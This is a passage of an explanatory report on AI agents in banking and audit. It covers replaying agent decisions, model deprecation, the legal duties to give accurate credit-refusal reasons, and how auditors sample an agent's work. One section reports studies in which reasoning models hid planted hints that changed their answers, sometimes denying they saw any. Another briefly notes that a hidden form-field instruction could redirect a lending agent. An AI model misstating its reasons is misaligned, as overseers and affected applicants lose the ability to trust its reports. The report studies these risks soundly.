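The averages of 94% to 95% in the top row make the decisions look more consistent than they were. Each case was run three times, and a two-to-one split still scores 67%, so the runs may have disagreed about the decision in roughly one case in six or seven. The bottom row probably understates consistency, because it counts any change of wording in a message as a different path.

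Some runs reached the same decision by substantially different paths. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always decided to escalate. But in one run it worded its search for earlier fixes differently and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry about 50 similar cases. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), an earlier study of 2,957 runs, describes an agent that quarantined a record with a negative price in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a person in only one. A supervisor would care about that difference even though the decisions match.

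Tightly constrained agents repeat their decisions more reliably. In DFAH-Bench, two small, locally run models had to use the same four tools in every case, and they repeated every step and decision exactly in all 99 groups of runs that Khatchadourian could score. A fixed sequence, like the one in the identity-check system, therefore seems to make a process easier to repeat as well as to reconstruct.

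### What no setting can fix

A replay also needs the old model, and a firm that rents its model may lose access to it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that requests to retired models fail, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a customer notice from the automation company Make, lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as unavailable on Anthropic's service from that date. Khatchadourian's earlier study included both models, so nobody can now repeat those models' runs on that service.

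OpenAI also stops offering a model through its standard service after a shutdown date. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, according to *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. It will have been available for about 16 months, while a US broker has to keep its business messages for three years.

Firms can *pin* a version by requesting a dated or fixed model rather than whichever one a general name currently points to. This prevents some silent changes but not all. Databricks hosts other firms' models, and its *Retired models policy* allows it to redirect requests temporarily to a similar version when a maker retires a model at short notice. Pinning would also not have protected customers from a fault, cited by Khatchadourian and Franco, that Anthropic reported in September 2025. Badly compiled software had produced odd outputs at certain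 batch sizes.

Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that the company's Opus models since version 4.7 reject any temperature other than the default, so customers can no longer set it to zero. It adds that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs".

A bank can avoid model retirement by running an open model on its own machines. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices). But the bank would have to keep the model, the old software and the same type of processor, perhaps for years.

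Outside data changes too. If the agent looks up the woman's credit file again next spring, it will get the file as it stands then. Khatchadourian therefore separates a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled rerun, which supplies the saved responses. The controlled rerun has no saved response to supply if the agent makes a tool call it didn't make the first time.

### Substitutes for an exact replay

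| Substitute | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs | The rest of the software turns these model outputs into the recorded decision | The model would produce them again |
| Pinned version | Which model the firm asked for | The provider's software and the outside data stayed the same |
| Repeated runs on saved inputs | How often the system reaches this decision now | The decision was right, or was equally stable at the time |

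A replay with stored outputs runs the software again but gives it the model's saved replies instead of new ones. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses a hash of each request to find the saved reply in its log. If the bank's software misread a recommendation to approve as a refusal, this kind of replay would expose the mistake, but it would not show whether the model would be likely to make the same recommendation again.

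The method also depends on how well a firm keeps its files. In tests on an agent that develops trading strategies, *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) replayed 44 of 44 decisions from records organised by stage, and none from the same files without that organisation. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) replayed stored model replies in ten scenarios without calling a live model. But only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because his system didn't yet substitute the tools' responses.

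Repeated runs are the only substitute that addresses the woman's complaint. The bank could run her saved application 100 times and report how often the agent refuses her. If it refuses her 97 times, the original refusal was not a fluke, even if it was unfair. If it refuses her 55 times, the outcome was close to a coin toss, and the bank would struggle to defend it, whatever reasons it gave.

The number of runs matters when a firm reports stability. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that reaches one decision 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, but eight runs will all agree only about 43% of the time. A vendor could therefore make its system look more stable by testing it less. This is harder to do if the vendor reports the number of runs and the share that reached each decision. If 100 runs all agree, the true rate of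 disagreement is probably below about 3%.

Agreement can also hide faults in the records. In DFAH-Bench, Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the records of 48 repeated runs, and the records still agreed perfectly with one another.

### Does any rule require an exact replay?

Khatchadourian and Franco write that regulators demand proof of identical outputs, but the guidance they quote is less strict. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, wants "consistent and traceable decision-making", and the US derivatives regulator wants proper documentation of AI outputs. A bank can meet either request without reproducing a paragraph word for word. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reads the EU AI Act and several other standards as assuming records that an independent party can check. On that reading, they require a trustworthy reconstruction of the decision.

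Neither the US banking guidance nor the EU AI Act calls for replaying individual decisions, and brokers can meet the SEC's rule without rerunning a model. The closest is the UK's SS1/23, under which an expert should be able to replicate a model's results. It is unclear whether the Prudential Regulation Authority would expect the same answer in every case or accept similar results over many cases. Accepting similar results seems more sensible for a language model, and a bank could demonstrate them with repeated runs for as long as the model is available.

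Reconstruction is probably enough for most purposes. But a supervisor who wants consistent decisions has good reason to ask how stable they are, and a bank can't measure that once the model is no longer available. It could run borderline applications several times on the day of the decision and send any that get different results to a person. Khatchadourian and Franco suggest something similar for high-stakes decisions. The bank would pay for a few extra runs, but if the woman complained two years later, it would already have evidence of whether her refusal was a fluke.

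## Do the reasons an AI gives describe how it decided?

A bank that can show its refusal wasn't a chance result must still tell the applicant why it refused her. The bank's letter to the woman who wanted a car loan cited her high debts and her change of job four months earlier. Those factors may have kept her score below the cut-off, or they may only sound like plausible reasons to refuse a loan. Whether the bank can tell depends on how it produces its reasons. It can calculate them from a conventional credit score. A language model will write reasons on request, but experiments have found that they often omit something that changed the answer.

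### What US lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B and interprets them in an official commentary. A lender must notify applicants within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and it must either state its reasons or tell them they can ask for them.

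The most important sentence for AI is in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, which requires a lender's reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on a credit score may cite only factors in the score, and it can't leave out a main factor because the connection with repayment looks odd. The CFPB's example of such a factor is the age of a car.

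The rule otherwise requires little. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short. The rule doesn't set a number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. A letter that read "time in current job" could be lawful without telling the woman how much longer she has to stay.

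The commentary also covers lenders that decide in stages. If an applicant fails at the credit score, the reasons must come from the score. If she passes but a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. An AI agent that reads bank statements and recommends a refusal fits neither description neatly, since it isn't a scorecard and there may be no officer. The lender's reasons must still be accurate. As *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* points out, an instruction hidden in a form field could put a lender in breach just by changing the real basis of a decision.

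#### The 2023 circular and its withdrawal

Lenders often use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders that used AI against just ticking the closest reason on the list. If an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation, even if the lender believed her profession predicted her income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would likely need to name the type of shop, or something equally specific, rather than "purchasing history".

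The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular among dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 circular on complex algorithms. The withdrawal gave lenders only limited new freedom, because the circular imposed no requirements and its main point is also in Regulation B, where an appendix states that ticking the "closest identifiable factor" doesn't satisfy the rule. The withdrawal mainly removed the worked examples. A lender could now argue that "insufficient income" is specific enough for a refusal based on the applicant's profession. The argument looks weak, because profession is the factor the model scored, but no current CFPB circular rules it out.

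The 2026 amendments to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July, left the duty to give accurate reasons unchanged, as *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* confirms. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) lists the amendments' three subjects: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The amendments may still affect how much anyone learns about a lender's reasons. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's guide, lenders are no longer liable under the Act for disparate impact. The guide says they remain liable for deliberate discrimination, including through neutral criteria that stand in for race or sex. To prove deliberate discrimination,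 a rejected applicant needs evidence of which factors the model used, so faithful reasons probably matter more to her than before.

Lenders have less reason to test for unequal outcomes, and Venable expects some of those outside the mortgage business to do less of it, partly because an internal analysis could come out in a lawsuit. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states allow such claims against other lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also allows five years to bring a claim, and a rented language model may be unavailable long before that period ends.

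### What EU law adds

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a significant decision about them is wholly automated. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what that information must include.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company. When CK asked how the company had assessed her, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score showing very good credit standing. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

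The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. If the real assessment differed from the one CK received, the company had to explain how it reached the real one. The court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank could therefore hand over a complete and accurate decision record without explaining its decision. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

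It is harder for CK to check what the company tells her. An expert in the Austrian proceedings wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months on either side of hers, so that she could verify the explanation. The CJEU didn't adopt the expert's proposal. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs up how much the applicant may see. CK might therefore have to rely on an official to check whether the company's explanation is true.

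#### The right in Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a further right, to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system on the Act's list. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the deployer must clearly explain the AI system's part in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on the system's output, even if they aren't wholly automated.

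It is uncertain whether anybody can use the Article 86 right yet. According to the law firm note *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), any remaining provisions that the EU did not postpone in July began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed articles. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the amended Article 113 (EUR-Lex) postpones until December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk.

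A bank could also cite the Act's exemption for existing systems, which would cover every scoring system now in use until its design changes significantly. An applicant could reply that credit scoring is already on the Act's list and that legislators chose not to change Article 86. The bank seems to have the better argument. If so, people refused credit by an old, unchanged system may never get the right in Article 86.

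### Calculating the reasons for a simple score

A *feature attribution* divides a score among the factors that went into it. A *counterfactual* describes a change to the applicant's details that would have altered the decision. Both are easy to work out when the score is a sum of points.

Suppose the car lender's model awards points for three factors. The woman scored 41, which the bank reports as 0.41, but she needed 45. The CFPB names two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. A negative shortfall means she did better than the average.

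| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 10 | 12 | 2 | 24 | 14 |
| Time in job | 6 | 13 | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Credit history | 25 | 21 | −4 | 23 | −2 |
| Total | 41 | 46 | 5 | 62 | 21 |

The applicant's main problem is her time in the job when the bank compares her with people who just passed, but it is her debts when the bank compares her with all applicants. Most people who just passed also have high debts, so hers don't stand out among them. Both rankings are accurate, and Regulation B accepts either. With three factors, the bank can list both problems and the order hardly matters, but with 20 factors and room for four reasons, the choice of comparison group could determine whether the letter mentions her debts at all.

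SHAP, probably the best-known attribution method, gives each factor a positive or negative value. It considers every order in which one could add an applicant's details to a typical case, and averages how much each factor moves the score. When the score just adds up points, the order makes no difference, and in SHAP's common form

*value of a factor* = *her points* − *average points in the comparison group*

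SHAP therefore gives her debts −14 if the bank compares her with all applicants and −2 if it compares her with those who just passed. Here it reproduces either of the CFPB's two methods, depending on the comparison group. To interpret a lender's SHAP values, readers need to know which group it used.

Suppose debt payments take 40% of her income, and each percentage point lowers her score by half a point, while each month in her job adds a quarter of a point. She is four points short, so the counterfactual is that she would have passed if her debt payments had taken 32% of her income, or if she had been in the job for 20 months instead of four. She can probably pay off some debt sooner than she can add 16 months in the job, so debt is the more useful reason for her, whichever ranking the bank prefers.

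A counterfactual about debts alone might satisfy the CJEU. It could fall short under Regulation B, because a lender may not omit a principal reason, and the applicant's time in her job looks like one. A bank operating in the EU and the US would do well to send both the ranked reasons and the counterfactual.

### When the factors interact

In many models, the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose a model takes off eight points only if an applicant has both high debts and a new job. The woman has both, and SHAP compares her with somebody who has neither. If the calculation adds her debts first, they take off nothing, and the new job then takes off eight points. In the other order, the debts take off eight. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns four points to each factor. If the bank tells her that her debts lowered her score by four points, she will expect to get four back by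 clearing them, but she would get eight.

Counterfactuals have a different weakness, which is that people may rely on them in ways the model doesn't support. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She might plan to earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and come back at 34. She would be assuming that the advice will still hold when she is older and better paid, and that saving more than the bank suggested can't hurt her. If the bank's model is irregular, either assumption may be false, and she has no way of knowing whether it is irregular.

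Günther and colleagues want lenders to attach a card that shows how far an explanation can be trusted. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, on German credit data. Their sample card includes advice to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it, with a warning that the advice stops being reliable if the applicant also opens a checking account. That condition is so odd that a credit officer who saw it would presumably want to recheck the model. An applicant who received only the savings advice would not know about the condition.

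The lender must first establish mathematically where the advice holds. Günther and colleagues developed the cards for models that take a table of facts about each person, not for agents that read 40 pages of bank statements. With such an agent, it is tempting to let the language model explain its own decision.

### Why a model's written reasons can be wrong

Many language models write a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, so banks may be inclined to file it as one.

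The model produces each word through a long series of calculations inside its network, none of which it writes down. The written working has some influence on later words, because the model processes it again before producing each one. But the model also processes the whole application again, so a postcode on the first page can make the word "refuse" more likely even if the working never mentions it. Training usually rewards a model for correct answers and for text that people like, and neither reward ensures that the working describes the calculations accurately.

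Reasons the bank asks for afterwards are even weaker evidence. The model then reads the file and the decision, and writes an explanation that fits both. It could do this equally well for another model's decision or a made-up one.

#### The hint experiments

Nobody can fully read a model's calculations, so researchers plant a known influence and check whether the model's text mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in May 2025. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint toward a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

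When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning often didn't mention the hint. According to results cited in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in as few as 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which some models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, then gave an answer that depended on one.

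Both of those models date from early 2025. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. They came from nine architectural families and ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. He used 498 questions from two standard examinations and six kinds of hint. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a user's opinion or an answer left in the question's metadata. Others gave the model a chance to exploit its grading software or use information it should not have had.

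Young found that the faithfulness of reasoning models varied with their architecture, their training method and the kind of hint. A bank therefore can't apply one model's published faithfulness rate to another, or assume a model that mentions a user's opinion in its reasoning will also mention a postcode.

Which text the bank keeps also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about differences in faithfulness between models' working and their final answers. If the working mentions the applicant's postcode and the final answer leaves it out, a bank that stores only the answer loses evidence that the postcode may have affected the decision.

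#### What the tests don't measure

These experiments cover only cases where a planted hint changed the answer. They don't measure how often a model misstates its reasons when it weighs ordinary facts such as debts and income, so a bank can't use a rate of 25% to estimate what share of its refusal letters give false reasons.

The tests may make written reasoning look worse than it is. A model can copy a hinted answer with almost no work, so it has little need to write anything about it. If the model had to compare three years of bank statements, it would probably need to write out its working to get the answer, and the text would show more of the real process. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2025 post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that makes a case for written reasoning, titled "CoT may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'" (CoT is short for chain of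 thought). This is a reasonable defence of reading a model's working for clues, but it doesn't help a lender much, because Regulation B requires an accurate letter, and one unmentioned factor can make the letter wrong.

The tests can also overstate how accurately a model describes its reasoning. They check whether the text mentions the hint, not whether it gives the hint its proper weight or describes everything else correctly. A chain of thought could pass by mentioning the hint briefly, even if it then attributed the answer to something else.

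The measurements are uncertain. A person, or more often another piece of software, must judge whether a vague sentence acknowledges the hint, and different judges can produce different rates. Models also change their answers by chance, so an experimenter who asks each question only once will blame the hint for some changes that would have happened anyway.

### Don't people make up their reasons too?

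A defender of AI lending could accept all of this and reply, with good evidence, that loan officers are no better. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. Similarly, a loan officer who dislikes an applicant's accent may sincerely believe that he refused her because of her debts.

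Regulation B doesn't hold officers to a higher standard either. The CFPB's commentary requires their stated reasons to relate to the factors they actually reviewed in the applicant's record. The officer did look at her debts, so his letter would appear to comply, even though it would be inaccurate and the refusal might well be illegal.

So it would be unfair to reject an AI system just because its explanations are unreliable. But a lawyer can test the officer's explanation by cross-examining him, for example about why he approved a man with higher debts in the same week. Questioning a language model is far less useful, because its answers are doubtful in the same way as its original explanation.

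If a bank still has the model and the saved application, it can run the same case 1,000 times with a different name on the form. It can't ask a bank officer to decide a case again as if he had never seen it. Cross-examination can reveal that an officer's account is inconsistent, but an experiment on a model can show directly that a factor changed the decision. The main weakness of such an experiment is that it tests only what somebody thought to vary, whereas a good cross-examiner can stumble on a motive that nobody suspected.

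### Testing the reasons

The bank can treat the agent's stated reasons as a hypothesis and test them. Suppose the agent refuses the woman in 97 of 100 runs on her saved application. The bank lowers the debt payments in the application to 32% of her income, changing nothing else, and the agent refuses her in 20 of 100 runs. The bank then restores the debts, changes only her postcode, and gets 96 refusals. The debts clearly matter, and there is no sign that the postcode does. The bank has 30 days to notify her, so it could run these tests before writing the letter.

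Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If the agent refuses her 55 times out of 100 with one postcode and 50 times out of 100 with another, the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs for each postcode, a difference of 550 to 500 refusals probably isn't.

Changing one factor at a time can mislead. Suppose the agent would refuse the applicant for her debts alone, and also for her new job alone. If the bank changes only one of these, the agent still refuses her, and a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered. The bank also has to change them together. Ten factors can be combined in 1,023 ways, which at 100 runs each means more than 100,000 runs for a single applicant. A sensible bank would test the likely combinations for each letter and run the full set on a sample of cases.

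Information that stands in for the postcode is harder to control for. The bank can change the postcode on the form, but the applicant's bank statements still name shops near her home, and the agent may infer the neighbourhood from those. If the tester changes the shops too, the applicant may appear to commute 300 miles to work, and the agent might react to that instead. An experiment that finds no effect of postcode is therefore decent evidence that the postcode field didn't affect the decision, but weaker evidence that the neighbourhood didn't.

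The bank can get reliable reasons more easily by using the language model only to extract facts from her documents and letting a simple points score make the decision. Under the CFPB's commentary, the reasons then come from the score, and the bank can calculate them exactly. The bank still has to check that the model read her payslips correctly, because a score calculated from the wrong income gives her a false reason. The score also leaves out facts it has no field for, such as a debt she is due to finish repaying next month, which the model might have taken into account.

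### Which duties can a tested explanation meet?

| Duty | What testing can supply | What the lender needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate principal reasons (Regulation B) | The factors that changed the decision | For a credit score, a ranking close to one of the CFPB's two methods |
| The procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | How far different data would have changed the result | The personal data that the system used, from the decision record |
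| The system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | The main elements | The system's role, from the log and the documentation |

Testing comes close to what Regulation B requires. A lender that has varied the stated factors, and the obvious unstated ones, has real evidence that its letter is accurate, while one that copies the reasons from a chain of thought does not, even if the reasons are right. The second lender would have trouble defending its letter if an applicant tested the model and the results contradicted the stated reasons.

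Rerunning the system as an experiment is not enough to meet the EU duties. CK was entitled to know which of her personal data the company had used, and reruns can't establish that if the company didn't save the data. A rerun also can't show whether a bank employee changed the system's recommendation before the letter went out.

No test can settle whether a factor *ought* to count. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* repeats Edwards and Veale's 2017 point that even an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person affected can't use it to contest or correct the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) goes further and argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate for credit scoring. It calls for a broad reading of "explanation" in EU law and for "justifiable AI", which would present a rationale or supporting evidence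 for a decision.

That is a stricter sense of the word than Regulation B's, since a US lender doesn't have to say why a factor counted. But it is close to what the woman would want. The bank may be able to prove that it refused her the loan because she had been in her job for only four months. If she is a nurse who moved from one hospital to another for better pay, she will ask why that makes her a worse risk, and somebody at the bank will have to defend the rule.

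## What do auditors accept as evidence?

The bank's auditor would have little reason to look at the decision to refuse the woman a loan. An auditor checks whether a company's financial statements are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to influence investors, and a loan the bank never made isn't in its accounts. The accounts do include the loans it approved, the interest it earned and the bills it paid. An auditor doesn't need to know why an AI system approved a loan or paid a bill if other evidence establishes that the resulting figures are right.

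The auditor has to show that this evidence is good enough. If the bank's own AI produced the records, the auditor has to decide how far to trust them. An inspector may also ask an auditor who used AI to examine the records how they knew the tool worked.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1105* requires auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and auditors need more where the risk of error is higher. It is appropriate if it is relevant and reliable. ISA 500, the equivalent standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), uses the same two terms. Many other countries follow ISA 500, which the IAASB has been revising.

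Under AS 1105, more of the same kind of evidence can't make up for its poor quality. Suppose the bank uses an AI agent to read each supplier's invoice, match it with a purchase order and a delivery note, and approve the payment. If the agent misreads invoices, a million entries in its log are no better as evidence than a thousand.

The agent's log is information that the bank produced, so the auditor must test the log's accuracy and completeness or the bank's controls over them. Even if a hash chain showed that nobody had edited the log, the auditor would want to compare it with something the agent didn't write, such as a statement that a supplier sends directly to the auditor. AS 1105 generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company.

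A new paragraph of AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and must either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over those steps. The PCAOB (2025) applies this paragraph to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so it first affects audits of calendar year 2026. The paragraph doesn't mention AI, but it fits the payments agent well. If the bank hands over a spreadsheet of amounts that the agent extracted from 12,000 emailed invoices, the auditor can't treat the spreadsheet as if the suppliers had written it.

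The invoices themselves may also be less trustworthy than they used to be, because AI makes convincing forgeries easy to produce. Under AS 1105, auditors don't have to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work if something suggests that a document isn't genuine. A good forgery won't show any such signs, so auditors will probably have to check with suppliers directly more often.

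### Section 404 and the bank's controls

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of listed companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on it. A control is a step that prevents or catches errors in the accounts, such as comparing an invoice with a delivery note. Under the PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 2201*, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the accounts are correct, when there is a single *material weakness*, meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error.

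US companies commonly assess their controls against a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to generative AI. The guidance isn't binding, but auditors and finance departments are likely to use it because they already use the framework.

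COSO's working definition of *reliance* is the part of its guidance that matters most to auditors. Management relies on AI when it uses the system's output as part of its evidence that a control works. COSO's example is a manager who approves accounting entries after seeing only the AI's matches between those entries and the supporting documents. When management relies on AI, the company should keep the prompt, the configuration and the model version, and be able to explain how it chose any sample and what it did about exceptions.

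If the AI only suggests matches and an employee repeats the matching on all the items or a sample, COSO doesn't count this as reliance on the AI and expects less evidence. That seems too lenient when the employee repeats only a sample. If she redoes 60 of 12,000 matches, the accounts still depend on the AI for the other 11,940.

### Why auditors test software less than people

Suppose an ordinary program blocks any payment that exceeds the purchase order by more than 2%. An auditor can try one payment above the limit and one below it. If the program blocks only the payment above the limit, it will treat similar payments the same way until somebody changes the code or the settings. The auditor then mostly has to check that nobody can change them without approval. Controls over these changes are part of what auditors call *IT general controls*, which also cover access to programs and how the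 company runs its computers.

AS 2201 also lets auditors use a strategy called *benchmarking*. If the general controls are effective and the auditor verifies that an automated control hasn't changed since the last test, the auditor doesn't have to repeat that test the next year. After some time, the auditor has to establish a new baseline.

When a person performs a check, the auditor looks at a sample from across the year rather than a single instance. A clerk who compares invoices with orders may do it carefully on Monday and skip it on Friday, so one correct comparison is weak evidence about the rest.

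Auditors can test ordinary software only once because it applies a fixed rule to all similar payments. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI agent's matching, because the agent has no fixed rule for deciding whether "12 office chairs" on an invoice is the same thing as "seating, one dozen" on an order. It might accept one wording and reject another. An agent that gets 3% of matches wrong will still pass a single test 97% of the time.

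Some systems can now make an agent's output repeatable, but that wouldn't solve this. Getting the same answer twice on an old invoice is no evidence of how the agent will handle next month's new ones.

The agent also does poorly on the factors that AS 2201 lists for benchmarking: whether auditors can match the control to a defined program, whether the program is stable, and whether there is a reliable report of its compilation date. A bank that uses a vendor's model may have no such report, and the vendor may change the model several times a year. A bank that runs a fixed model on its own machines would do better, but the auditor still couldn't predict from one invoice how the model would treat the next.

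### How many payments should the auditor test?

It therefore makes sense to test the agent's matching much as auditors test the clerk's, by drawing a random sample. The auditor starts from the highest error rate that would be acceptable, say 5%. If the agent really made mistakes in 5% of payments, each payment in the sample would be correct with probability 0.95, and the chance that all *n* were correct would be 0.95ⁿ. For 58 payments, that is 5.1%. For 59 it is

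0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485, or just under 5%

An auditor who finds no mistakes in 59 payments can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5% or higher, fewer than one sample in 20 would come out so clean. A lower limit, or a single mistake in the sample, makes the job much bigger:

| Error rate the auditor wants to rule out, with 95% confidence | Payments to test if none is wrong | Payments to test if one is wrong |
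|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

With a 5% limit, a sample of 59 payments with no errors is consistent with almost 600 wrong payments out of 12,000. Auditors can accept this because they also test the amounts in the accounts directly, and because under AS 2201 a control can be effective without working every time. They need more evidence where a mistake could be more serious.

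#### When the model changes

The arithmetic holds only if one unchanging process handled all the payments. If the vendor replaces the agent's model on 1 September and the auditor spreads the 59 payments evenly over the year, only about 20 come from the new model. Even if all 20 are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the new model's error rate is below about 14%.

The new model matters most under section 404 because the auditor's opinion on controls applies to a particular date, usually the end of the financial year. The auditor would need about 59 payments from the new model alone to keep to the original limit. The auditor can separate payments by version only if the bank's log records which version handled each one.

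If the vendor's auditor has reported on the vendor's controls, that report can help establish when the model changed. AS 2201 allows auditors to use such reports, but one that describes the controls without testing them is no evidence that they work. A report on the vendor's security and change procedures wouldn't show how accurately the model matches this bank's invoices.

#### When errors cluster

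In a case that COSO describes, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in suppliers' contracts. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs and much worse on scanned faxes. Suppose the payments agent reads clean invoices perfectly but gets every faxed invoice wrong, and 2% of invoices are faxes. A random sample of 59 invoices then has about a 30% chance of containing no faxes. If it has none, the auditor would correctly conclude that the overall error rate is below 5%, but would miss a fault that affects every supplier who sends faxes.

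People's mistakes cluster too, for instance when a clerk is new to the job. An auditor can allow for this by sampling the risky group separately, but has to know which group that is. The obvious way to find out is to check the bank's own tests of the agent.

#### Which treatment suits an agent?

AS 1105 also allows an auditor to examine every item, for example when software can do the work effectively. An ordinary program could compare the supplier, order number and amount for all 12,000 payments, and people could check those where the match depends on the wording. The program's comparisons would have no sampling error, though it could still miss a forged invoice whose details all agreed.

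The auditor should probably test each part of the process separately. The 2% limit is ordinary software, so the auditor can test it once or twice and rely on the controls over changes to it. For the agent's matching, the auditor needs to test a sample of payments for each version of the model, or check every payment where that is practical. If an employee approves the payments, the auditor should sample her work as well.

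The auditor doesn't have to run the agent again for any of this, but the bank must keep the invoices, orders and delivery notes, along with a reliable record of each decision.

COSO suggests that companies may need to change what they mean by a control failure, because generative AI will always make some mistakes. Instead of a pass or fail, a company could set acceptable ranges for measures such as accuracy and bias. This is reasonable as long as the company sets the ranges before it sees the results. But an auditor would also need to know how large the mistakes are, because a system that is 99% accurate could still get the largest invoice wrong.

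### Did the reviewer really review?

Many companies will respond to doubts about an agent by having someone approve its work. Suppose an accounts manager at a bank has to approve every payment the agent proposes. Her approval gives the bank a second chance to catch a mistake only if she reads the invoices, but the log may contain exactly the same approvals if she clicks "approve" without looking.

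If a manager reviews an AI agent's payments, the auditor has to test that review as well. AS 2201 requires auditors to determine whether a control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. They can't infer that the control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. If the agent made no mistakes, the payments would be correct even if the manager checked nothing. PCAOB staff warned in 2013 that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective.

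AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking is never enough by itself, and staff may take more care when an auditor is watching.

A manager's questions to suppliers, and the payments she rejected, with her reasons, can help show that she reviewed the invoices. The times of her approvals can also suggest that she didn't. If she approved 300 payments in 20 minutes, she spent an average of four seconds on each, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that she read the invoices. AS 1105 requires the auditor to resolve such inconsistencies.

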